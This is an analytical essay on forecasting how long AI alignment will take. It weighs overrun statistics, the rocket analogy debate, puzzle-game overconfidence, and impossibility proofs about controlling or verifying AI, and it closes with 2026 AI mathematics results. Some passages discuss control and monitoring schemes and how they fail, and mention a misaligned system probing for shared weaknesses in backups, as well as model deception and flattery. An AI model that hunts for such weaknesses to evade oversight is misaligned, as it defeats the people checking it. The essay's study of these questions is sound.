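When no class clearly fits, a forecaster can give each one a weight that reflects how likely it is to be the right comparison. If *b* is the average logarithm of a class's overrun factors, *s* is its log-spread and *w* is its weight, the combined forecast has

combined *b* = sum of *w* × *b*

combined *s*² = sum of *w* × *s*² + sum of *w* × (*b* − combined *b*)²

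The last term measures how much the classes' forecasts differ. It can't be negative, so any difference makes the overall forecast wider than a typical class's forecast.

Three equally weighted classes with typical factors of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, and a log-spread of 0.5 each, would give a combined factor of 1.55 and a log-spread of about 0.62. If the typical factors were instead 0.5, 1 and 2, the combined factor would be exactly 1, because the underrun in one class cancels the overrun in another, and the log-spread would rise to 0.75. Averaging therefore produces a large upward correction only when most of the weight lies on classes that overran.

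Combining classes also limits how far someone can move the estimate by picking a convenient one. If a pessimist insists on including the missiles, and the other two classes show no bias, the combined factor is 1.36, compared with 2.5 for the missiles alone.

With the first set of classes, OpenAI's four-year estimate becomes a median of 6.2 years, or the autumn of 2029. That forecast gave about a 17% chance of a solution by December 2026, and none came. Excluding solutions by that date moves the median to the summer of 2030 and leaves about a 9% chance of meeting the original target. These figures assume somebody is still working on the problem at roughly the rate OpenAI promised.

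P versus NP has no overrun factor to include in the average, because nobody set a date for solving it and nobody has solved it. A forecaster who gives weight to problems like that should put that weight into *q*, the probability that no solution ever comes.

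## Whether mistakes about alignment are more likely to be bad news than good

Everyone who estimates how much work alignment will take has probably overlooked something. If people mostly overlook problems, estimates should go up even before anyone knows what those problems are. If people overlook solutions about as often, estimates should only get wider.

### The rocket argument

Yudkowsky expects mistakes about alignment to be bad news. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless, he said that he was certainly wrong about something, and compared himself to people building a rocket for the first time. They will be wrong about something too, he said, but it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel you thought was required". Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, transcribed the passage and replied to it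 in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023).

Step by step, the argument is:

1. People attempting something for the first time are wrong about part of it.
2. When people are wrong about a complicated machine, it seldom works better than they expected.
3. Nobody has yet built an AI far more capable than people, and such an AI would be a complicated machine.
4. So whatever people are wrong about in alignment will probably make it harder.

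Mistakes seldom help in engineering. Very few possible arrangements of metal and fuel will reach orbit, and a rocket's builders choose one based on their beliefs about heat, vibration and thrust. If one of those beliefs is false, they have designed the rocket for conditions it won't encounter. People also seldom solve a problem by accident. Thomas Edison was not going to pick tungsten for the filament of a light bulb without thinking hard about filaments, and it took decades before anyone switched to it.

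Pope doubts that machine learning resembles rocketry, because researchers can often swap one component of a neural network for another and get much the same behavior, while swapping a part could destroy a rocket. A reader of his post objected that rockets have interchangeable parts too, and that random changes would also damage a neural network. Even if Pope is right, being able to swap components mainly makes it easier to build an AI that works, which may still not reliably do what its developers intend.

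### Whose mistake it is

Pope's main objection is that the effect of a mistake depends on who makes it. A mistake in an aerospace engineer's reasons for believing a rocket will work makes the rocket less likely to work, while a mistake in an outside critic's reasons for believing it will fail makes it more likely to work. Pope counts Yudkowsky among the critics. Most of Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI point toward disaster, so finding a mistake among them should, on average, make him more hopeful.

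Probability theory supports Pope here. Suppose a critic puts the chance of disaster at 90%, thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the supporting arguments is flawed, and would drop to 50% without that argument. The current estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so the critic must expect to be at 100% if the argument holds up. The critic can't consistently expect finding the flaw to raise the estimate.

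Pope can imagine one exception. Before looking at any evidence, someone might put humanity's chance of surviving AI at one in a million, then raise it to one in ten thousand after finding hopeful arguments. A mistake in those arguments would be bad news. But Pope sees no sign that Yudkowsky reasons this way in anything else he has said about AI.

Forecasters can also be too gloomy because they missed a solution. Someone assessing a spacecraft in advance might realize that the heat of reentry will destroy it, but not think of inventing a ceramic tile that can survive the heat. As the Edison example suggests, builders rarely discover such a tile by accident, but they can find one by looking for a solution. They will find new problems as well, so this makes pleasant surprises possible but not typical.

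A more careful version of the rocket argument compares Yudkowsky's expectations with everyone else's. If he is right, alignment is harder than most people think, as new projects usually are. If they are right, it is easier than he thinks, which would supposedly be unusual. But the people who usually find a project harder than they expected are its planners, and Yudkowsky isn't the planner. The observers in Buehler and colleagues' study were too pessimistic. Like the planning fallacy, the rocket argument is therefore a reason to raise an estimate that comes with a plan, but not to raise a critic's forecast that every plan will fail.

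Machine learning has also had pleasant surprises. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. Yudkowsky once described a world where less goes wrong than in ours, and one of his examples was that these networks worked there on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked on the first try in our world too, after less than a day's work. Pope argues that people should estimate how hard alignment is partly from how hard machine learning research has turned out to be, since it offers many more examples.

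One example chosen by a critic doesn't establish a trend. It also isn't clearly good news when AI becomes more capable sooner than expected, because the deadline for alignment comes sooner too. A forecaster who underestimated machine learning may have been too pessimistic about the research while also overestimating the time available for it.

### First launches

Of 48 rocket families that preceded SpaceX's Falcon 1, 25 succeeded on their first orbital launch attempt, 2 partly succeeded and 21 failed. Day (2006) published this count in *Our rockets always blow up*, three days after Falcon 1 crashed into the Pacific in March 2006. Many people believe that new rockets usually fail on their first flight, and some said so after the crash.

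That is a success rate of 52%. With so few launches, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 66%, so Day's conclusion that most new rockets succeed is less certain than it sounds. But the count does rule out the idea that first attempts almost always fail. Day points out that an airplane that loses an engine can still glide to a landing, while a rocket that loses one crashes. Yet about half of first attempts succeeded, even though the builders surely held some false beliefs about their rockets.

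The count is a poor test of Yudkowsky's claim, because he compared results with expectations and Day lists only results. If the builders had been 90% confident on average, about 43 of the 48 rockets should have succeeded, so 25 successes would show serious overconfidence, but they would show none if the builders had expected even odds. Day also has no category for a rocket that did better than its builders planned, so the list couldn't contain the kind of surprise Yudkowsky thinks is rare.

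Some of these rockets were not entirely new. The one that launched Sputnik was a modified version of a missile that had already flown. Experience did not guarantee success, since Ariane 1 succeeded on its first attempt and the later Ariane 5 failed, while Delta 3 failed and Delta 4 succeeded. If the first failure of a powerful AI could be catastrophic, a success rate of about one in two is alarming, whatever the builders expected.

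### The price of succeeding the first time

Rocket builders usually get to try again, so they have little reason to pay for near certainty on the first flight. When SpaceX's Starship failed on its first full launch in 2023, Yudkowsky drew a lesson about AI from it. A critic replied that SpaceX had not gone to great lengths to avoid the failure, so it suggests only that avoiding it would have cost at least 1% or perhaps 10% more.

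On this view, the important question is how much the need to succeed the first time adds to the cost. Suppose deploying a powerful AI safely is as hard as getting a rocket with twice the thrust of any earlier one to fly correctly the first time. If that requirement added 10% to the cost, developers could manage. Doubling the cost would be a serious problem but not a hopeless one. A tenfold increase would create a hard political problem, since somebody would have to persuade or force every developer to pay it.

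These multipliers act like overrun factors for effort. If the field grows by 20% a year, as Roger assumes, 10% more work adds about six months, and ten times as much work adds 12.6 years.

The size of the multiplier depends on how reliability improves with spending. If each round of checking catches the same share of the remaining faults, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% doubles the cost. If the chance of failure halves each time spending doubles, the same improvement costs ten times as much. The failure rate for first launches of rockets has been close to 50%. Cutting that to 1% would cost nearly seven times as much under the first assumption and fifty times as much under the second. Neither assumption has much evidence behind it for rockets, let alone for AI.

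A project that gets only one attempt can still run experiments beforehand. A rocket company that had to succeed on its first launch would still test its engines and materials, and alignment researchers can experiment on today's models. They disagree about how much these experiments reveal about a system more capable than people. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raemon's account of the puzzle exercise, points out that there is no direct evidence that researchers' successes with current systems will carry over. Succeeding the first time might take only a little extra effort if the results carry over, but could take enormously more if they don't. The comparison with rockets doesn't show that they don't.

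### Nine failed plans

Raemon's three junior researchers were playing *Baba Is You*, a game that normally lets players learn how a level works by moving things around. They were about 70% confident in their plans, but all nine failed. After one or two failures, one researcher lowered their confidence to 60%.

If the nine estimates had been accurate and independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about 1 in 40,000. But a player who has misread a level will probably make several bad plans for it. Treating each player as a single observation raises the chance to about 3%, which still suggests overconfidence.

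The design of the exercise also made failures more common. Players tried again only if their last plan had failed, and two of them had already completed a couple of easier levels using the same method. If those two players completed two levels each, the full record is four successes in thirteen plans, or 31%, which is better than zero but still far below 70%.

Raemon later tried the exercise on a group that included more experienced people, several of them more pessimistic, and thought they did better overall. One solved the level on the first try. Another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working. A third failed three times after giving each plan about a 50% chance, which would happen one time in eight even if 50% was right. This player had expected surprises but not the particular errors that occurred. The group differed from the first in both experience and outlook,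 so the results can't show whether pessimism helped.

Players of a puzzle game have a good reason to believe unlikely assumptions, because they know that the level has a solution. Consider a player who at first gives an assumption a 10% chance of being true, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the level can be solved in some other way. Once the player takes into account that a solution exists, the chance that the assumption is true becomes

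0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

That is almost exactly the confidence Raemon's players reported. The formula is sound, but 5% is far too low for the chance of having missed something. If that chance were 90%, the assumption would be only 11% likely to be true.

Alignment researchers have no guarantee that their problem has a solution, so a plan's need for a doubtful assumption isn't evidence that the assumption is true. An assumption that looked 10% likely should stay at 10%. The reasoning that misled the players would be even less reliable in alignment.

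### Does the exercise count against both sides?

One commenter on Raemon's post thought the nine failures could count against predictions of doom as much as against alignment plans, since both rely on abstract reasoning about unfamiliar systems. Another reader replied that the players had made a more specific error by coming to believe whatever their plan required. Mistakes that all favor the plan are a reason to demand much stronger evidence that any plan will work, whereas random mistakes would justify wider ranges.

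The reply is right that the players trusted their plans too much, but they also made a mistake in the other direction by being too sure that there was no other way. They said that the level was impossible unless their assumption held. All nine of these claims were false, because the assumptions were false and the levels had solutions.

Alignment researchers can expect too much of their own agendas, while critics who find fault with every agenda they know of can conclude too quickly that nothing can work. This supports raising the estimate for a particular plan, but it gives much less support for raising an estimate of how long the whole field will take, because someone else may find a route that nobody has thought of yet.

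The game can't show how often claims of impossibility are correct, because it has no impossible levels. One reader suggested a fairer test, in which some levels would have no solution and players could either write a plan or prove that no solution exists. That would measure overconfidence both in plans and in claims of impossibility. The reader expected people to do even worse at it.

### Ten requirements

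Another commenter defended the pessimistic reading by pointing to cryptography, where the standard advice is not to invent your own encryption system. Confident amateurs have often ignored this advice, and other people have then found major flaws in their systems. A new system is more likely to be weak than strong, because its designer has to get many things right and an attacker needs only one flaw.

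The commenter's example has ten requirements, each with a 70% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting them all is

0.7 × 0.7 × … × 0.7 = 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%

By this reasoning, a plan whose parts are uncertain will probably fail. To have an even chance of success, the designer would need to be about 93% sure of each part.

The result depends heavily on the requirements being independent. Suppose researchers think alignment is equally likely to be generally easy or generally hard. If it is easy, each requirement has a 90% chance of being met, and if it is hard, each has a 50% chance. Each requirement still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all ten is 35% if alignment is easy and 0.1% if it is hard. That averages to about 17%, roughly six times the 3% chance if the requirements were independent.

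Someone who knew nothing about the difficulty shared by ten requirements might consider every chance of meeting each one, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. Each requirement would then have an average chance of 50%, and the chance of meeting all ten would be 9%. If the requirements were independent, each with a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all ten would be only 0.1%. So a long plan is more likely to succeed when the uncertainty is about a difficulty that all its parts share than when each part's chance is separate.

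Redundancy helps even more. If each requirement can be met in two independent ways, each with a 70% chance of working, the chance of meeting any one requirement rises to 91% and the chance of meeting all ten rises to 39%. Duplicating the whole plan is far less effective. Two independent plans, each with a 2.8% chance of success, give only a 5.6% chance that at least one succeeds, because a single failed part still ruins the plan it belongs to.

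Backups are less useful if they tend to fail together. If the second method works only 20% of the time when the first has failed, the chance of meeting all ten requirements is about 6%. An intelligent adversary would look for such shared weaknesses, which is why some people compare alignment to building a prison rather than a bridge. Pope thinks the comparison with computer security is misleading, because an AI in training does not face adversaries in the way a computer system does. Pope's argument gives some reason to trust backups during training, but it is less reassuring about a system that training has already left misaligned, because that system might itself look for the weakness.

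Repeated attempts help most when people can learn from them. Suppose a plan must meet ten requirements, and each attempt at a requirement has a 70% chance of working. If researchers can see which requirements they missed after each failure and retry only those, they have a 92% chance of meeting all ten within four rounds. If they instead replace the entire plan after each failure and learn nothing, four attempts give them only an 11% chance. Raemon's players were closer to the second case, since they learned from each failure that one assumption was false, but not what was true.

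Some requirements may be testable only on the final system. If researchers get four tries at seven of the ten requirements but only one try at the other three, the chance of meeting all ten falls from 92% to 32%.

| Assumption about the ten requirements | Chance of meeting them all |
|---|---|
| Independent, one try | 2.8% |
| Alignment equally likely to be generally easy or hard | 17% |
| Two independent methods for each | 39% |
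| Two methods for each, usually failing together | 6% |
| Four rounds of repair for each | 92% |
| Four rounds for seven, one try for three | 32% |

Every row starts from a 70% chance of meeting each requirement, yet the results range from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The results therefore depend less on the 70% than on how many requirements researchers can test only once. Nobody knows how many such requirements alignment has, or whether there are ten requirements in total. Anyone who wants to use the 2.8% figure should list the requirements and explain, for each one, why an early experiment couldn't reveal a failure.

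### Whether being unsure means being safe

Some people reason that because nobody has any idea how a situation will go, it will be fine. Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", and in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and thought that society should go ahead with AI.

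Alexander's counterexample is an alien starship a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect from it, but that would hardly be a reason not to worry. If someone listed a hundred things the aliens might do, and only one was killing everyone, that wouldn't make the risk 1%, because the scenarios may not be equally likely and anyone can lengthen the list by splitting them. The same objection applies to pessimists who argue that alignment is probably hard because there are more ways for it to be hard than easy.

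Base rates don't settle the matter either, because the answer depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Alexander notes that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture without any of them killing everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. He also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second count is rough, since a species can also disappear by evolving into its successor.

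Cowen also makes fun of people who worry because of a "nine-part argument". If an argument for disaster needed nine independent steps, each 70% likely, it would be only 4% likely to hold. The same arithmetic makes a ten-part alignment plan look hopeless. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, answers that the danger doesn't depend on so many steps. He thinks most outcomes are bad once intelligence greater than ours is shaping events, and that a reader can reject many of the detailed assumptions and still reach that conclusion. In effect, he claims the case for disaster has redundancy, as optimists do for alignment when they point to several approaches that could each work. Either side can make the other's case look weak by treating every step as essential.

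The best reply to Alexander is that uncertainty doesn't imply danger either. A reader of Mowshowitz's post observed that people who were truly uncertain about AI safety would move toward each other, with optimists becoming more pessimistic and extreme pessimists such as Yudkowsky more optimistic. Widening an estimate of alignment effort pulls the chance of meeting a deadline toward 50% in the same way. Alexander largely agrees. He thinks a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. By that standard, his own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which was 33%, also needs a specific argument.

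The answer also can't be 50% for every question about timing. Someone who gives a 50% chance that alignment will take more than ten years, and a 50% chance that it will take more than fifty, implies that there is no chance it will take between ten and fifty years.

Telling forecasters only that they might be wrong doesn't tell them which way to move their estimates. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute's blog argues that an estimated risk of 1 in 1,500 is still the best guess unless the forecaster has some idea whether errors in the model make the outcome more or less likely.

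Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the risk is 20% if it is. The overall risk becomes about 2%, thirty times the original figure. A pessimist who started at 99% and made the same allowance for error would come down to about 91%. Allowing for error moves both estimates toward 20%, but that figure came from a judgment about AI, not from the uncertainty itself.

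Uncertainty can still justify a safety margin, because solving alignment too late could be catastrophic, while solving it earlier than necessary does relatively little harm. But delaying AI to allow extra time would postpone whatever good it can do. Cowen gives the example of fire, which people were right to adopt even though it could burn down their homes. But no single fire could have killed everyone, and people learned to control fire by surviving their mistakes.

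## What the record says about very long and infinite estimates

The history of overruns contains almost no very long estimates, because organizations seldom start projects they expect to take two hundred years and don't budget for ones they believe are impossible. It therefore gives little support to the claim, made by people who favor widening, that it counts against very long estimates of alignment effort as much as against short ones. Other records do test very long and infinite estimates.

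### Abandoned projects

Most overrun statistics cover only finished projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left terminated projects out of their IT data because organizations tend not to track those projects' final costs, and they expect that including them would have made the results worse. Statisticians call such projects censored, meaning we know only that each one needed more time or money than it had used when it stopped.

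Suppose ten projects are each planned to take one year. Eight finish, after 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0 years. The other two teams give up, one after two years and one after four. The median overrun factor of the eight finished projects is 1.5. The two abandoned projects would have taken more than two and more than four years, so both belong in the upper half however long they would have taken, and the median for all ten is 1.7.

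Including the unfinished projects changes the upper end of the estimate more than the middle. Two projects in ten were not done after three times their schedule, but a planner who saw only the finished projects would think that tripling the schedule was completely safe. No multiplier in this record is large enough for a client who accepts only a 10% chance of running late.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical statisticians use for patients who drop out of a study, includes the abandoned projects without guessing how they would have ended. Each time a project finishes, the method multiplies the share still unfinished by the fraction of running projects that did not finish at that moment. After six finishes, 40% remain. One team then gives up, which leaves three running, and the last two finishes cut the share to 27% and then 13%, where it stays. The data don't show whether the last project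 needed one more year or was impossible. The method also assumes that the team that gave up had the same prospects as those that carried on. If it quit because the work was going badly, 13% is too low.

How far censoring can distort a median depends on how many projects people abandon. If a share *a* would all have overrun badly, the true median lies at this percentile of the finished projects:

percentile = 50 / (1 − *a*)

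If a fifth of projects are abandoned and counted as infinite overruns, the median overrun for all projects is the 62.5th percentile among the finished ones. Only 495 of the 4,677 IT projects cost more than twice their estimates, so the median would reach a factor of 2 only if organizations had abandoned about 44% of the projects they started. Leaving out abandoned projects probably hides some bias in the IT data, but it is unlikely to hide enough to raise the median to 2.

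Leaving out unfinished projects can matter more for an average. Buehler and colleagues left four unfinished theses out of their mean of 55.5 days. Those students had not finished after two semesters, or roughly 240 days, and counting each as 240 days raises the mean to at least 75 days. If the four predicted about the same time as everyone else, the overrun factor rises from 1.6 to at least 2.2. The share of students who finished on time needs no such correction, since 29.7% matches 11 of all 37 students, not 11 of the 33 who finished.

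Correcting for censoring therefore strengthens the case for raising estimates that come with a plan. It gives much less support to the claim that a problem has no solution, because people abandon projects for many reasons. For example, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan. Treated as a censored observation, this shows only that the plan's overrun factor is above 0.2, which fits almost any view of how hard alignment is.

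### Proofs that nobody can control advanced AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the best-known case for an infinite estimate. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concludes that people can't stay safely in control of an intelligence superior to their own while benefiting from it.

There are four kinds of control in the argument, illustrated by a self-driving car and its passenger. Under explicit control, the car stops at once when told to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, but decides that a workout would do the passenger good and drives to the gym.

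Yampolskiy argues that explicit control fails because of the order "Disobey!" An AI disobeys whether it follows this order or not, so it is not under control in either case. Delegated control fails because the AI makes all the decisions. The two kinds in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. On this view, people can have "Safer AI" but never AI that is 100% safe, and Yampolskiy thinks anything less than 100% is unacceptable when the risk is extinction.

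The paradox is weaker than it looks, since no soldier can obey an order to disobey either. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede this in *Impossibility Results in AI*, where they list the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions", say that it covers only explicit control, and note that it would apply equally to controlling a human being, or oneself. The case for calling the problem unsolvable therefore depends mostly on the premise that anything short of perfect safety is useless. That premise is a judgment about acceptable risk, and someone who would accept a one in a million chance of disaster has no reason to call the problem unsolvable.

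A more serious argument comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) applies this result, known as the halting problem, to AI. If a checker could tell whether any given program would ever do something unsafe, it could also be used to solve the halting problem. For any program, we could write a second program that runs the first and then does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe exactly when the first one stops, so checking the second would tell us whether the first stops. Therefore no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every nontrivial property of what programs do.

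The main reply was *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER accepts that Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on arbitrary programs, but points out that engineers only need to reason about the particular program they have written. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers have formally verified an entire operating system. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated some of this, and argued that a superintelligence might run any program as part of its thinking. CSER answers that its designers could build it not to. The physicist Matthew Fox, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), also disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem.

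In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and propose building provably aligned ones instead. In one of their designs, a second program judges each output of an AI that is certain to finish its computation. If it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default answer. The design guarantees alignment only if the second program judges every output correctly, and they admit that defining this program is the main difficulty. The design therefore avoids the undecidability theorem but leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved.

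The dispute has since moved to systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that someone could certify a fixed system as aligned at a given moment, but proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether the certificate will still hold after the system next modifies itself. A second AI supervising the first would need its own certificate, and so would a third supervising the second.

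The words "in general" limit this result in the same way as the earlier one. Designers could let a system make only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such methods and says that each must sacrifice the system's generality, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. The theorem doesn't establish how large the sacrifice has to be. If it is small, alignment could still be achievable.

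### Two meanings of "impossible"

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible." The word can mean that a proof of impossibility exists, given certain axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that."

A history of overruns can't weaken a valid proof, so the only useful questions are whether the proof is correct and whether it concerns the goal people actually have. The ancient problem of squaring the circle shows why the second question matters. The task is to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this can't be done, but anyone can draw a square as close to the right area as they like, and other tools make an exact solution possible. Similarly, the theorems about AI rule out a perfect, universal checker, but somebody who needs only a reliable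 system of a particular design is working on a different problem.

A forecast that nobody will solve a problem can be scored if it comes with a date, but a confident one loses much more if it is wrong than it gains if it is right. Yampolskiy quotes one writer's snap judgment that humanity had about a 1% chance of solving alignment in the next 20 years. If someone else had said 50%, a solution within that period would favor the second forecaster by 50 to 1, while the absence of one would favor the first by only about 2 to 1.

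Other pessimistic forecasts are harder to score. VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) takes its title from a figure that Yampolskiy gave in an interview. The figure is a judgment and doesn't follow from any theorem about control. If the predicted extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

Very long estimates can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. In a remark reprinted by Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. That is a fairly optimistic view of the research. His pessimism comes from having less time and from the penalty for failure, and evidence that researchers work faster than expected would address only the shortage of time.

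### Experts who said it couldn't be done

In 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested that people might never achieve powered flight, and the Wright brothers flew that December. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a nuclear reactor nine years later. Yudkowsky uses flight and nuclear energy to argue against declaring safe AI impossible. A claim that something can't be done covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single working method refutes it.

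But many denials were correct. People spent centuries trying to square the circle and to build machines that run forever without fuel, and the skeptics were right about both. Chemists who doubted that any mixture of reagents would turn lead into gold were right too.

Famous failures are a biased sample of experts' claims that something is impossible. A claim that was proved wrong makes a good story, but few people write about an engineer who correctly rejected a perpetual motion machine. Suppose experts have called a hundred goals impossible and people later achieved ten of them. If history books mention eight of the ten mistakes but only four of the ninety correct claims, a reader will conclude that experts who say "impossible" are wrong two times out of three, when the true rate is one in ten.

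Censoring has the opposite effect. A denial without a proof can still be refuted if someone achieves the goal. That could happen for some of the ninety goals, so one in ten is only a lower limit on the share of denials that are wrong.

We can't work out the net effect of these biases without a list of denials compiled before the outcomes were known, and no such list exists for technology as a whole. The famous cases do show that a leading expert's failure to see a way is weak evidence that there is none, particularly in a young field. But we can't use them to estimate *q*, the probability that no solution ever comes.

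### How long mathematical problems stay open

The record is better for mathematics than for technology, because people date conjectures and list the unsettled ones. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 open. In the simplest model that fitted the data, each open conjecture had a constant 1% chance of being settled each year, so the average wait was 100 years. A lognormal model with a median of about 67 years and a log-spread of 1.2 fitted about as well.

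Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, applied the Kaplan-Meier method to a similar list and found a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of all conjectures are still open 117 years after somebody poses them. The three models give these chances that mathematicians will have settled a conjecture:

| Model | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
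| Constant rate, average wait of 100 years | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| Lognormal, median of 67 years | 6% | 41% | 82% |
| Constant rate, half-life of 117 years | 6% | 26% | 69% |

Leaving out the open problems would make mathematicians look much faster. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists four conjectures that mathematicians settled between 1962 and 1973, which had been open for 8, 24, 60 and 78 years. The average for these solved problems is 42.5 years, less than half the wait that Hisano and Sornette estimated.

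Both lists are also biased toward long waits. A conjecture proved within a few years rarely becomes famous enough for Wikipedia, and Hisano and Sornette think many of these are missing. So the table describes problems with a reputation for being hard. That may reconcile it with Paul Christiano's view, quoted by Yampolskiy, that clean algorithmic problems "are usually solvable in 10 years, or provably impossible". Christiano was describing problems in general, including the forgotten ones, which are the majority.

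Hisano and Sornette used their model to put a 41% chance on somebody settling P versus NP by 2024. A constant rate of 1% a year gives that figure over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed. But by 2012 mathematicians had failed for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance for the remaining 12. The problem is still open, so 11% looks like the better forecast, though a single case is weak evidence.

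### The problems that AI settled in 2026

At 1% a year, mathematicians should settle fewer than one of the 84 open conjectures annually. That rate stopped being a useful guide in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced on August 1 that an unreleased model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, came in November. An article in Scientific American had earlier described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems".

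The conjecture record was accurate about the past, but it measured how fast human mathematicians worked, so anyone who had used it to predict another century of waiting would have been badly wrong. Estimates that alignment will take decades usually rest on the same kind of experience and could be wrong for the same reason.

Several of the answers were negative. On November 24, OpenAI released two results, which Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional solid with flat faces. The other was positive. It gave a method for linear programming, a standard optimization problem, whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Researchers had sought such a method for decades.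 A week later, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

An infinite estimate for proving the Hirsch conjecture would have been right, because the conjecture is false. Experts had not reliably known which goals were impossible. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, which most mathematicians had believed, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Much faster alignment research might produce a solution, or it might produce a proof that a favorite approach can't work. Either would settle a question that people had expected to stay open for decades.

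### Forecasts that expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he underestimated it too. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

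The largest error concerned mathematical research. In December 2024, over a thousand published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem. By November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This took less than two years instead of the expected 29, an overrun factor of about 0.07. On a logarithmic scale, the error is about as large as the worst missile overrun in Marshall and Meckling's adjusted data, but in the opposite direction.

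Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months' time took six to 18 months, a factor of 1 to 3. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, has come true at 70 to 90% of the speed it described, a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. So the people with plans ran somewhat late, much as nuclear engineers do, while onlookers expected progress to take far longer than it did. The student observers in Buehler and colleagues' study also overestimated how long things would take, but by less.

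The score depends on which forecasts are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by August had predicted too much too soon. Three of those four came from the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger's sample is tiny, and the forecasts that Todd scored may be less independent than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's own early forecasts were too slow largely because they often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters hedged the same way, many of the misses had a single cause. Todd also found that people who expected little effect on employment and economic growth had been right so far.

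Onlookers' forecasts of technical progress can be several times too long, and a critic who is sure that alignment will take half a century should allow for that error. But Todd scored predictions about what AI can do, not about how long alignment will take. Many pessimists about alignment expected AI to advance quickly, and they were closer to the truth about that than most.

### Whether AI can do alignment research

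AI advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a proof ten thousand times, and a proof checker will reject every failure using very little compute. Some alignment work can be checked this way too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

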